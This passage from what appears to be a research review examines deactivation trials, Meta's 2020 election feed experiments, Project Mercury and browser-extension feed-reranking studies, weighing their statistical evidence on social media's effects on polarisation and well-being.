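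Taken alone, the estimate would count as significant. Its p-value is 0.015, which means that if leaving had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 1.5 per cent of the time. But the researchers tested eight main outcomes on each of two platforms, sixteen in all. If leaving affected none of them, one would still expect 16 × 0.015 = 0.24 results this strong. There were three, namely the vote estimate and the falls in political participation on the two platforms. Dividing 0.24 by 3 gives 8 per cent as a rough estimate of the share of such findings that are false. The researchers' more refined calculation gave 7.6 per cent, above the 5 per cent limit they had set in advance.

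Facebook may still have affected votes even though the result failed this test. The confidence interval runs from −0.046 to −0.005, and its width implies that, even before any correction, the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift only if the shift was about 0.029 or larger. An effect large enough to decide a close election could therefore be too small for a trial of nearly 20,000 people to detect reliably.

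Bak-Coleman and colleagues find the size of the estimate striking, because voters had formed their opinions of a sitting president over years, and a few weeks off Facebook might not have undone any of its influence. However, leaving Facebook lowered participants' opinion of Trump by only 0.013 SD. Given how opinions and votes were related in the control group, that should have moved the vote score by about 0.008, less than a third of the estimate. Any real effect is therefore probably smaller than 2.6 points.

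### Bosnia and Herzegovina

Asimovic and colleagues chose to run their experiment in the week around 11 July, when Bosnia and Herzegovina commemorates the Srebrenica genocide and arguments about the war intensify. People who left Facebook for that week had 0.24 SD lower regard for other ethnic groups than the control group did. The researchers had expected them to feel warmer towards those groups after missing a week of the arguments.

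To find out why, the researchers compared towns using census data. The effect appeared almost entirely among people in ethnically homogeneous towns, and there was none in mixed towns. People who left Facebook most often said they had spent the extra time with friends and family. In a town where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group, they may have given up some contact with other groups on Facebook and talked more with people of their own ethnicity. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers thought of comparing towns only after seeing the main result.

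The trial also lost more people from the group asked to leave Facebook than from the control group. Among people who received an email with their assignment, about 60 per cent of those asked to leave completed the final survey, against 75 per cent of the controls. A script checked twice a day that accounts were still closed, and the team excluded anyone who came back and ignored a warning. Among those who finished, the researchers detected only one initial difference between the groups, which was that the controls used Facebook somewhat more often. Adjusting for this barely changed the results, but more tolerant people may have been more likely to drop out of the group asked to leave. The result is stronger evidence that the direction of the effect can differ between countries than that the effect is as large as 0.24 SD.

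### Well-being

People who leave tend to report feeling slightly better. The 2020 surveys asked participants how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. In their paper on emotional state, Allcott and colleagues calculate that the effect of leaving Facebook, 0.060 standard deviations, would move someone in the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. This effect is 22 per cent of the average effect of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness.

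The effects differed by age. Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for all other groups were less than half as large. Leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger users. The result for young women matches a common worry about Instagram, but it needs confirmation from another trial because the researchers had not specified these comparisons in advance. The effects were not clearly larger among people who were more active in politics, which does not support the idea that people felt better merely because they avoided election content.

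The same paper compares its results with those of seven earlier randomised trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. This comparison is the closest thing to a meta-analysis of this design. The smallest effect was an improvement of 0.02 SD among 151 people. Small trials are noisy, so their large estimates deserve less weight than the 2020 figures. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (2024), another deactivation trial, found both effects named in its title.

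Using social media less, rather than leaving it, may also help. The Hamilton Project (2026), an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution, describes a 2020 trial among about 2,000 American adults that paid some of them to cut down. They were still using social media less after the payments ended. Reduced use modestly improved well-being, and participants reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using their phones for longer than they had intended.

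Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, December 2025) describes a plan to extend it. After pilots with 894 people in three countries, the researchers intended to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries reduce their social media use for two weeks. A trial that broad could show whether Bosnia and Herzegovina is an exception.

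### Project Mercury

Meta also ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen. The study became public through a lawsuit that US school districts brought against Meta and other platforms. It began in 2019 and was meant to cover polarisation, news habits, well-being and daily social interaction, according to Morris in *Allegations against Meta*. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents described in a report carried by Carrier Management (2025). The school districts allege that Meta then ended the research and did not publish the findings.

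According to the court filing, the company told staff that the "existing media narrative" about social media had influenced the results. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact* recounts that some employees disagreed. One wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another compared keeping quiet to the conduct of tobacco companies.

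Meta spokesman Andy Stone, quoted in Legal Reader, gave a different account. He described the work as a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome expectation effects, where people feel better after leaving a platform because they expect to. He said that the attempt failed and that Meta stopped the study for this reason.

This objection is serious, and it applies to every trial in this section. Participants know whether they have left Facebook, and no placebo can hide it from them. Having the control group leave for one week, as in the 2020 trial, reduces the problem but does not remove it, because people who leave for six weeks may still expect to benefit more. Expectations are less likely to explain why people who left knew less about the news.

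An expectation effect would be a reason to distrust the result, but not necessarily to withhold it. As scientific evidence, Project Mercury adds little to the published trials. It lasted a week, and the public filings do not give the size of the effects, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta accused of burying internal study*. Its importance in court is a separate matter, because the dispute there concerns what Meta knew and disclosed.

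### What replaces the platform

A deactivation trial compares using Facebook with whatever people do instead. In the 2020 trials, some participants let the researchers track their phone use. About three-quarters of the time they saved by leaving Facebook went to other apps, as did all of the time saved by leaving Instagram. Use of TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter rose by a few minutes a day each.

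Many leavers therefore replaced one ranked feed with others. If leaving Instagram has no effect on polarisation, Instagram may not polarise its users, or TikTok and YouTube may polarise them just as much. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations or show what effect a chronological feed on Instagram would have.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that such results give a regulator little to act on, since abolishing social media is realistic only for particular groups such as children. They would rather test changes that a platform could make. Their objection is fair when these trials are used to judge a ranking algorithm. The results are still somewhat relevant to a government considering a ban for children, although the 2020 participants were all adults.

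The trials are also short. The effects of years of use could persist through a few weeks away, so the trials could understate them, but some effects of leaving may shrink with time. Asimovic and colleagues suggest that people who leave gradually find other sources of news, which might explain why a week without Facebook reduced people's news knowledge more in Bosnia and Herzegovina than four weeks did in the United States.

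### The collective trap

A trial that pays some people to leave a platform cannot show whether people would be better off if everyone left together, because the participants' friends stay behind. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) approached that question by asking more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on everyone leaving together.

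The researchers first asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, they used a standard method in which a student names her lowest price and then receives a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she takes the money and leaves. Otherwise she keeps her account. She has no reason to misstate her price, because going too high could lose her an offer she would have liked and going too low could commit her to leaving for too little.

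TikTok users asked for an average of $55 to leave the platform, and Instagram users asked for $47. When the researchers told them that all the other participating students at their university would be offered money to leave too, the averages fell to $39 and $37, since a platform with fewer friends on it is worth less. Finally, the researchers asked about shutting the accounts of all participating students, including the users' own. On average, TikTok users would have paid $24 for this to happen, and Instagram users would have paid $6.

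These answers are consistent because being the only one to leave the platform is different from everyone leaving. Let u(1, all) be a student's well-being, in dollars, if she and everyone else use TikTok, u(0, all) her well-being if only she leaves, and u(0, none) her well-being if nobody uses it. The first question measures u(1, all) − u(0, all), which is 55. The last measures u(1, all) − u(0, none), which is −24. If u(0, none) is set to zero, u(1, all) is −24 and u(0, all) is −79.

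| Situation over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| The student and everyone else use it | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone else uses it and she does not | −$79 | −$53 |

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) found that the average TikTok user would be better off if no one had the platform, but would need to be paid $55 to leave it by herself for four weeks. Economists usually infer a product's value from what people would accept to give it up. For 1,000 such users, that method implies a benefit of $55,000 over the four weeks, while their answers about a collective shutdown imply a loss of $24,000. Including students who did not use the platforms raised the average amount students would pay for a shutdown to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram, which suggests that the platforms also harm people who don't use them.

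Students most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying on a platform that they wished their whole network would leave. To check whether students simply disliked technology companies or wanted their classmates to put their phones down, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps. Students placed a clearly positive value on keeping those.

The exact dollar figures are less certain. The researchers promised a collective shutdown only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram survey estimated the chance of that at about 45 per cent. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so doubt about the shutdown probably made the average valuation too high. But only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to leave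 may like the platforms less than others do.

The prices are also hard to reconcile with the deactivation trials, in which people who left while others stayed felt slightly better. Students may value things that questions about mood don't measure, such as hearing about a party, or they may overestimate how much they would miss the app. The 2018 trial gives some support to the second explanation, because people put a lower value on Facebook after four weeks without it.

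The share of users who would rather a platform did not exist depends on how researchers ask. In the priced choice, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would have paid for a shutdown on their campus. When researchers asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said yes. The two measures disagree about which platform a majority of users would rather be without.

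## Feed experiments run jointly with Meta

Deactivation trials cannot isolate the effect of feed ranking. In a project on the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to alter the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users and to let outside academics analyse the results. The 2020 deactivation trials were part of the same project.

### Who ran the project and who took part

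Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose 15 colleagues to join them (Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023). The academics proposed the questions and designs. Meta could refuse a proposal only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023). Meta's staff altered the feeds and co-wrote the papers. As in the deactivation trials, Meta paid for the research and the academics had the final say. The academics took no money from the company and published their analysis plans in advance.

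The academics did not hold the raw data. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project for three years as its independent rapporteur, described the arrangement to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics could check code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it. Academics who work with platforms often become temporary employees, which gives them both a salary and the data, but this team did not get the data because it refused the salary.

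Meta recruited participants through survey invitations at the top of their feeds in August and September 2020. For the Facebook experiments, it invited 14.6 million people, of whom 193,880 (1.3 per cent) agreed. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned participants before and after the election and paid them at least $5 or $20 per survey, depending on the wave. Liberals were more likely to agree than other users, so in the second week the team began inviting more moderates and conservatives, according to the supplement to Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, another paper from the project. The recruits were also heavy users. Those who kept the normal feed spent 73 per cent more time on Facebook each day than the average American user. The researchers weighted the survey answers to match the population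 of users, which corrects for the traits they recorded but not for other differences between people who agreed to take part and those who did not.

### What changed in the feeds

The project published three feed experiments in July 2023. Each lasted about three months, from late September to late December 2020.

Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, led two of the experiments. One gave people a chronological feed, and the other removed every post that a friend, group or page had reshared from someone else.

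In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether people become less polarised if they see less from their own political side. A Facebook model gave each user a score from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and each page or group a score based on its audience. For a user classified as conservative, Facebook then ranked all posts from conservative friends, pages and groups lower in the feed, including non-political posts such as holiday photographs. The researchers made this demotion as strong as they could without leaving some people with almost empty feeds.

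All three papers measured what share of the posts people saw came from like-minded sources and what share came from the other side:

| | Normal feed | Chronological | No reshares | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, including those with the normal feed | – | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | About 23,000 on Facebook | 23,377 on Facebook |
| From like-minded sources (Facebook) | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
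| From the other side (Facebook) | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| From untrustworthy sources (Facebook) | – | Up by more than two-thirds | Down | Down by over a quarter |
| Change in polarisation | – | None detected | None detected | None detected |

"Untrustworthy" here means that Meta's fact-checking partners had caught the source posting falsehoods at least twice. The chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook but cut uncivil content by almost half. People with chronological feeds also spent much less time on the platforms.

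These are large changes in what people saw. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts from 143 to 92 on a typical day. Yet none of the three experiments detected a change in affective polarisation or in how extreme or partisan people's opinions on issues were. The clearest effect on what people thought or knew was in the reshares experiment, where participants without reshares knew less about the news. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports less certainty that this would hold for users in general. Guess's explanation for the lower knowledge is that reshares spread more posts from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

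The three null results together are weaker evidence than three separate replications would be, because they share a control group. The project randomly assigned its recruits to that group or to one of several altered feeds, and the normal-feed figures are identical in all three papers. If the control group was by chance unusually calm or angry, the error would carry over into every comparison.

Two later papers from the project reached similar results. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political adverts from the feeds of some of their 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram participants for six weeks before the election, and found no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues removed posts by repeat spreaders of falsehoods. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure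 to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, reports that this cut exposure to those sources by about 70 per cent among the treated half of nearly 16,000 users, but changed none of ten outcomes on either platform. Rizoiu points out that there was little to remove, about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day.

### What a null result excludes

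A null result means that zero is among the values compatible with the data, not that the effect is zero. The confidence interval gives the other compatible values. In the advertising experiment, the 95 per cent intervals for affective polarisation exclude any change larger than 0.043 SD, according to Allcott and colleagues. Affective polarisation in America has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year over the long term, so six weeks of political adverts on Facebook may have had no effect or may have added as much as about two years of average growth.

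Nyhan and colleagues state that they can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each of eight attitudes. That limit comes from the least precise of the eight measures, which tracks how closely people's votes and opinions of candidates followed their ideology. The estimate for that measure is a rise of 0.056 SD, with a range from 0.001 to 0.111, and it is not significant after correction for multiple tests. The range excludes the hoped-for result, that people who see less from their own side become less partisan about candidates, but it includes a rise of 0.1 SD, which few people would call negligible across a whole electorate. The test for affective polarisation was more sensitive. Nyhan and colleagues put the smallest effect they could reliably detect in their sample at 0.019 SD, or a little under a year of average growth in affective polarisation.

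### The argument over what the nulls mean

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that the studies added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarisation. The journal *Science*, which had published three of the first four papers, objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed. Wagner told Hendrix that nobody serious had claimed that social media was the sole cause of polarisation.

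Nyhan and colleagues interpret the results more cautiously. They suggest that the treatment may have been weak, because explicitly political posts make up only about 7 per cent of what the median user sees. If that share held for the 51 like-minded posts that participants lost each day, they lost three or four political ones. Persuasion is also difficult, particularly late in a presidential campaign, and Wagner considers an election the least likely time to find a fall in polarisation. For ethical reasons, the team would only reduce like-minded content, and adding more of it might raise polarisation by more than removing it lowers polarisation. The experiment also could not undo years of earlier use, although the researchers found no sign that effects differed between new and long-standing users.

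In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, uses these experiments to estimate social media's total effect on polarisation. He takes 0.03 standard deviations (SD) as the upper limit on the effect of changing one user's feed for about six weeks. To allow for friends' feeds, longer exposure and other platforms, he guesses that the total effect would be 10 or 20 times as large. That gives at most 0.3 to 0.6 SD, compared with a rise in American affective polarisation that he puts at 1.1 SD over 40 years. He also calls the experiments consistent with social media having caused the entire rise, though that would require a multiplier of nearly 40.

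Cunningham doesn't believe that social media caused most of the rise in political hostility, but his reasons don't come from these experiments. He points out that hostility was rising before social media existed, and that much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. His multiplier is a rough guess, and someone who thinks that friends' feeds hardly matter would choose a much smaller one. The experiments can't settle that disagreement because they changed only individual feeds. They are evidence against the simpler idea that people's hostility would quickly fade if Facebook showed them less from their own side.

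### The emergency measures

Around the election, Meta also changed the normal feed by introducing 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Some of these measures ranked untrustworthy news lower. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the measures overlapped with the chronological-feed experiment and that the published paper on that experiment had not reported them. Using a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, they found that the share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent after 3 November 2020 and stayed lower until March 2021.

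The overlap matters most for the original paper's finding that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, which readers could attribute to Facebook's ordinary algorithm. As a rough calculation, if the measures cut the share in the ranked feed by 24 per cent from 3 November, for 51 of the study's 91 days, and left the chronological feed untouched, the gap without them would have been about 32 per cent. If they had applied from the first day, the gap without them would still have been 22 per cent. The two studies define untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of election falsehoods could have hidden part of the measures' effect, so the true correction may be larger.

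The consequence for the null result on polarisation is harder to calculate, because the experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta had deliberately toned down for half the study. The usual ranking might have polarised people more, but nobody measured that. Rizoiu makes the same point about the experiment that removed untrustworthy sources, which tested extra filtering on a platform that Meta was already filtering.

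Guess and colleagues replied that the results in their original paper held for the algorithm in use at the time, that they had warned readers that a different ranking might give different results, and that their overall conclusions stood. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* also reports a disagreement over disclosure. Meta said it had been forthcoming about the measures, while Wagner said Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Bagchi and colleagues observe that a platform could in principle improve its algorithm when it knows researchers are watching. They offer no evidence that Meta did so, and the company had an obvious other reason to act in November 2020. But the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 measures remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot correct the results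 for them.

### Independence by permission

In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner, after more than 500 hours of meetings, called it "independence by permission". He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but argued that the project should not be a model for later ones, because Meta decided what the academics could be independent about.

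Some academics wanted to design new rankings and test whether they reduced polarisation, but Meta refused, so the experiments could only test removing or weakening things Facebook already did. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) later tested new rankings without the platforms' help and found that they reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, so the limit may have affected what the joint experiments found.

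Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one incident that fits this description, a team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher told the team that it could have used network data, because another team on the project had some. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. It is also unclear why Meta's staff recommended finishing the feed experiments first. They had told Wagner that they expected those papers to show the smallest effects, but experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to place in a leading journal.

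A later exchange concerned the measurements. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of the project's academics, reject the charge that they let industry partners control how variables were coded. Their critics answer in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate. Both positions are tenable, because the academics chose the analyses but used Meta's model to classify users as conservative and Meta's fact-checking system to classify sources as untrustworthy. An outside team cannot rebuild either one. None of this suggests that anybody altered a result, and a company trying to flatter itself would be unlikely to publish the finding that removing reshares made people less informed.

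### Access since 2020

The project's newest results, from July 2026, still describe feeds from 2020. In their review of earlier feed experiments, Stray, Baker and colleagues mention no other series run in partnership with a platform, though others may exist. They ran their own study without a platform partner, as did Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues with their experiment on X.

Outside researchers can apply to reanalyse the 2020 data, which Princeton DSS, the university's data service, lists as restricted. The lead applicant needs a doctorate or equivalent, and approved researchers work inside a secure "virtual data enclave" run by ICPSR, an academic data archive. They can check the published analyses and use the old data to study new questions, but they cannot run a new experiment. When Bagchi and colleagues wrote, the dataset on news links that revealed the emergency measures had not been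 updated since 2022.

Munger argues in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that platforms change too fast for anyone to replicate experiments like these. The experiment that removed untrustworthy sources already can't be repeated in the United States, because Meta ended third-party fact-checking there in April 2025 and no longer produces the ratings the experiment requires.

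## Experiments that change feeds without the platform's permission

Meta refused to let the academics in its 2020 project test rankings of their own design. Other researchers avoid the need for permission by altering the page in a user's browser, paying people to choose a setting the platform already offers, or building feeds on a network open to outsiders. They choose the questions and keep the data, but they have to recruit every participant themselves and often control only part of what each participant sees.

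### How a browser extension changes a feed

When someone opens X in a desktop browser, X's servers send a batch of posts in the order that the ranking algorithm has chosen. An extension, a small program that participants agree to add to their browser, can catch the batch before the page displays it. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues used an extension that works in five steps:

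1. It collects the first batch of posts, usually 50 on X and Reddit and 45 on Facebook, and sends their text to the researchers' server.
2. Software on the server, usually a language model, scores each post, for example on how insulting it is.
3. The server puts the posts in a new order. It can also remove some or add others, but it leaves adverts and posts without text where they were.
4. The extension passes the new list to the page, which displays it as an ordinary feed.
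5. The extension records which posts appear on the screen, how long the user keeps the site open, and what the user likes, shares or writes.

The control group's posts also go to the server and come back in their original order. The server always replies after half a second, so both groups wait the same total time, about one to two seconds. Otherwise the experiment would partly measure how people react to a slow website. Stray and colleagues also increased the delay gradually during each participant's first two weeks, before any reranking began, because a sudden slowdown might have led people to remove the extension.

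These extensions work only in desktop browsers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones. Stray and colleagues therefore recruited people who did at least 30 per cent of their social media use on a computer. Participants still saw the platform's usual ranking on their phones, so the treatment was weaker than a change on every device would have been. An extension also can reorder only the posts that the platform sends, so researchers who want to add others have to collect them elsewhere.

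### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used an extension on X to test whether hostile political posts make people colder towards the other party. A language model identified the political posts in each participant's feed and checked them for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of the average feed.

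The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. The researchers only observed for the first three days. Over the next seven, they moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent. In a parallel experiment with its own control group, they inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

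The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than their controls did (0.17 to 4.79). Each interval comes close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because they come from different people and both effects are in the predicted direction. About three-quarters of participants said that the extension had not affected their experience of X, so participants' expectations, which are a problem in every deactivation trial, probably explain little of the result.

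The experiment cannot show how long the change lasted, and its conditions made finding one more likely. Piccardi and colleagues selected people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political and told them to use X every day, only through the browser. Someone who mostly follows football on a phone would see far fewer of the posts that the extension moved.

### Five new rankings on three platforms

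Stray and colleagues tested whether other rankings could have a similar effect for longer and on more than one platform. They invited researchers to submit designs, and a panel of academics judged the entries. The experiment tested three of the entries and two rankings added by the organisers. The 9,386 participants used Facebook, X or Reddit, and the study ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election.

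The table gives each ranking's effect, in standard deviations, on affective polarisation and on an index of users' experiences. A negative number in the last column means worse experiences. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically significant.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Polarisation | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves constructive posts and comments up | −0.015* | −0.025* |
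| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same and moves hostile ones down | −0.042 | −0.016* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts with posts that defy party stereotypes | −0.020* | −0.064 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that both parties' supporters would probably value | −0.011* | −0.010* |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15 per cent of the feed | −0.044 | −0.068 |
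| All five pooled | | −0.027 | −0.038 |

The two Uprank rankings use Perspective, software from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates the tone of a text. Uprank Bridging sorts posts by the average of six ratings: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The version that also demotes toxic posts uses

score = C − ½M − ½T

C is that same average. M averages the ratings for fearmongering, for stereotyping, and for a combined category of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. T averages toxicity, threats, insults and attacks on someone's identity.

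In an invented example, an angry but well-argued post about a governor has a C of 0.60, an M of 0.50 and a T of 0.30, while a story about an uncle who votes for the other party has a C of 0.50, an M of 0.10 and a T of 0.10. Uprank Bridging puts the angry post first because its C is higher. With the penalties, the angry post scores 0.20 and the story 0.40, so the story goes first. Both rankings moved posts by an average of about 30 per cent of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

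Challenging Stereotypes uses a language model to find political surprises, such as a prominent conservative who supports a Democrat, or Texas producing more solar energy than California. It also looks for posts that a user is likely to view differently from their source. For example, someone who usually agrees with Fox News might see a Fox News post she is likely to disagree with, on the theory that people listen more readily to an unwelcome point from their own side. The model estimates her agreement with the post and the source from her survey answers on nine political issues.

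Add News draws half of its posts from moderate outlets and a quarter each from outlets on the left and right, then matches them to topics in the user's feed. Its designers wanted people to know more about the news, but it did not detectably raise knowledge. It had the largest estimated effect on polarisation.

### Bridging-based ranking as a tested intervention

Bridging-based ranking favours items likely to be valued by people on opposing sides. Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to that definition. A language model gave each political post two ratings from 1 to 5, for how valuable, interesting and engaging it would be to an average Democrat and to an average Republican. A post qualified if both ratings were at least 3, and its final score was the lower of the two.

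The experiment provides little evidence that this kind of ranking reduces polarisation. The estimate of −0.011 SD has a confidence interval from about −0.05 to +0.02, so the effect could be zero or as large as the average of all five rankings. Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate corrections to posts, applies the same idea to ratings from real people. Diverse Approval used a model's guesses about two imaginary people, and its designers did not systematically check whether actual Democrats and Republicans agreed with those guesses. The weak result could be due to poor guesses or to a flaw in the idea.

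Stray and colleagues also use "bridging" to mean the constructive tone that Perspective measures. Moving posts with that tone up the feed had no significant effect on its own, but moving them up and hostile posts down did. This suggests that demoting hostility matters, which fits the result from Piccardi and colleagues. However, the two Uprank rankings did not differ significantly from each other, and Add News worked about as well without demoting any posts for their tone.

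### What the pooled result means

The pooled fall of 0.027 SD is in an index that combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap in warmth towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, with an interval from −3.0 to +0.1, which is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Participants became slightly warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, by about the same amount. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. There was no detectable effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

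American affective polarisation has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so Stray and colleagues equate a fall of 1.5 degrees with reversing two and a half years of growth. The conversion depends heavily on the measure. At the rate of 0.021 SD a year that the 2020 deactivation study used, a fall of 0.027 SD would reverse about 15 months. Such comparisons express small effects in a familiar unit, but they do not show whether feeds contributed to the historical rise.

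Pooling, which Stray and colleagues had committed to before the experiment, made it possible to detect such a small effect. The pooled estimate measures the average effect on polarisation of rankings designed by informed researchers. No platform would run an average of five rankings, and a company choosing one would need the separate estimates, which are much less certain. All five estimates are in the same direction, but they share one control group, as in the experiments with Meta, so they do not independently confirm one another. The pooled result has a p-value of about 0.02, above the 0.005 threshold that a strict correction for the ten main outcomes would require.

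The result may depend on X. Among people who had not used X on their computers before the reranking began, the estimated fall in polarisation was 0.015 SD and not significant. That group is smaller and its estimate is compatible with the overall effect, so it is unclear whether the rankings would reduce polarisation on Facebook and Reddit alone.

### Who stayed in the study

Many people left along the way:

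| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Kept it for a week and completed the first survey | 9,386 |
| Answered the survey before the election | 5,700 |
| Answered the final survey in January 2025 | 3,739 |

Participants who dropped out in the first week cannot have made one ranking look better than another, because everyone had the normal feed for at least the first 14 days. Later dropout could have. If a ranking annoyed the most partisan participants and they left, those who remained would look less polarised even if nobody's attitudes had changed. However, Stray and colleagues found almost identical response rates in the treated and control groups, and background traits predicted response equally well in both. Their analysis also compares each person's later answers with their earlier ones, which removes fixed differences between those who stayed and those who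 left. Dropout would therefore bias the results only if people whose attitudes were going to change differently left one group more than the other.

Only 53 per cent of the 9,386 participants answered either later survey, so the estimate for polarisation rests on about 5,000 people. The sample is also unusual, since only 3.7 per cent of those who completed the screening questions ended up in it.

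The treatment was shorter than the study. The two Uprank rankings began on 6 September, but the other three began in early October on X and Reddit and on 21 October on Facebook. By the pre-election survey, some Facebook feeds had been reranked for little more than a week. By the final survey, participants had used the new rankings for roughly three to four months. Stray and colleagues think this was long enough for users to adjust, citing industry experience that adjustment takes about three months.

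### Time on site

A platform might accept a less polarising feed more readily if people kept using it. In the pooled results, participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (about 7 per cent) and 0.20 fewer on Reddit (about 11 per cent), but 0.32 more on X (about 11 per cent). Average use was only a few minutes a day on each site. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking does not always maximise use, and that a change that benefits society can sometimes benefit the business too.

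These figures may not describe all five rankings, because they are almost identical to the same paper's results for the two Uprank rankings alone. A simple average of the five separate estimates is −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. These changes are in the same direction as the reported figures, but the gain on X is less than half as large. Diverse Approval, the purest form of bridging, reduced time on X by half a minute a day. The extension also could not detect whether people made up the difference on their phones.

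Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X when they moved hostile posts up or down the feed. With only 1,256 participants, they could have missed changes of the size that Stray and colleagues report.

### Switching X's own algorithm on and off

A browser extension can test a ranking that does not yet exist. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the effect of X's existing ranking. The researchers paid American users, recruited by the polling company YouGov, to stay on either the "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the final survey. X offered both settings to everyone, so the researchers needed no cooperation from the company. They used an extension only to record what some participants' feeds contained.

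Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the default algorithmic feed and 24 per cent used the chronological one. Random assignment within each group produced two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on, which had only 1,206 people, and one on switching it off.

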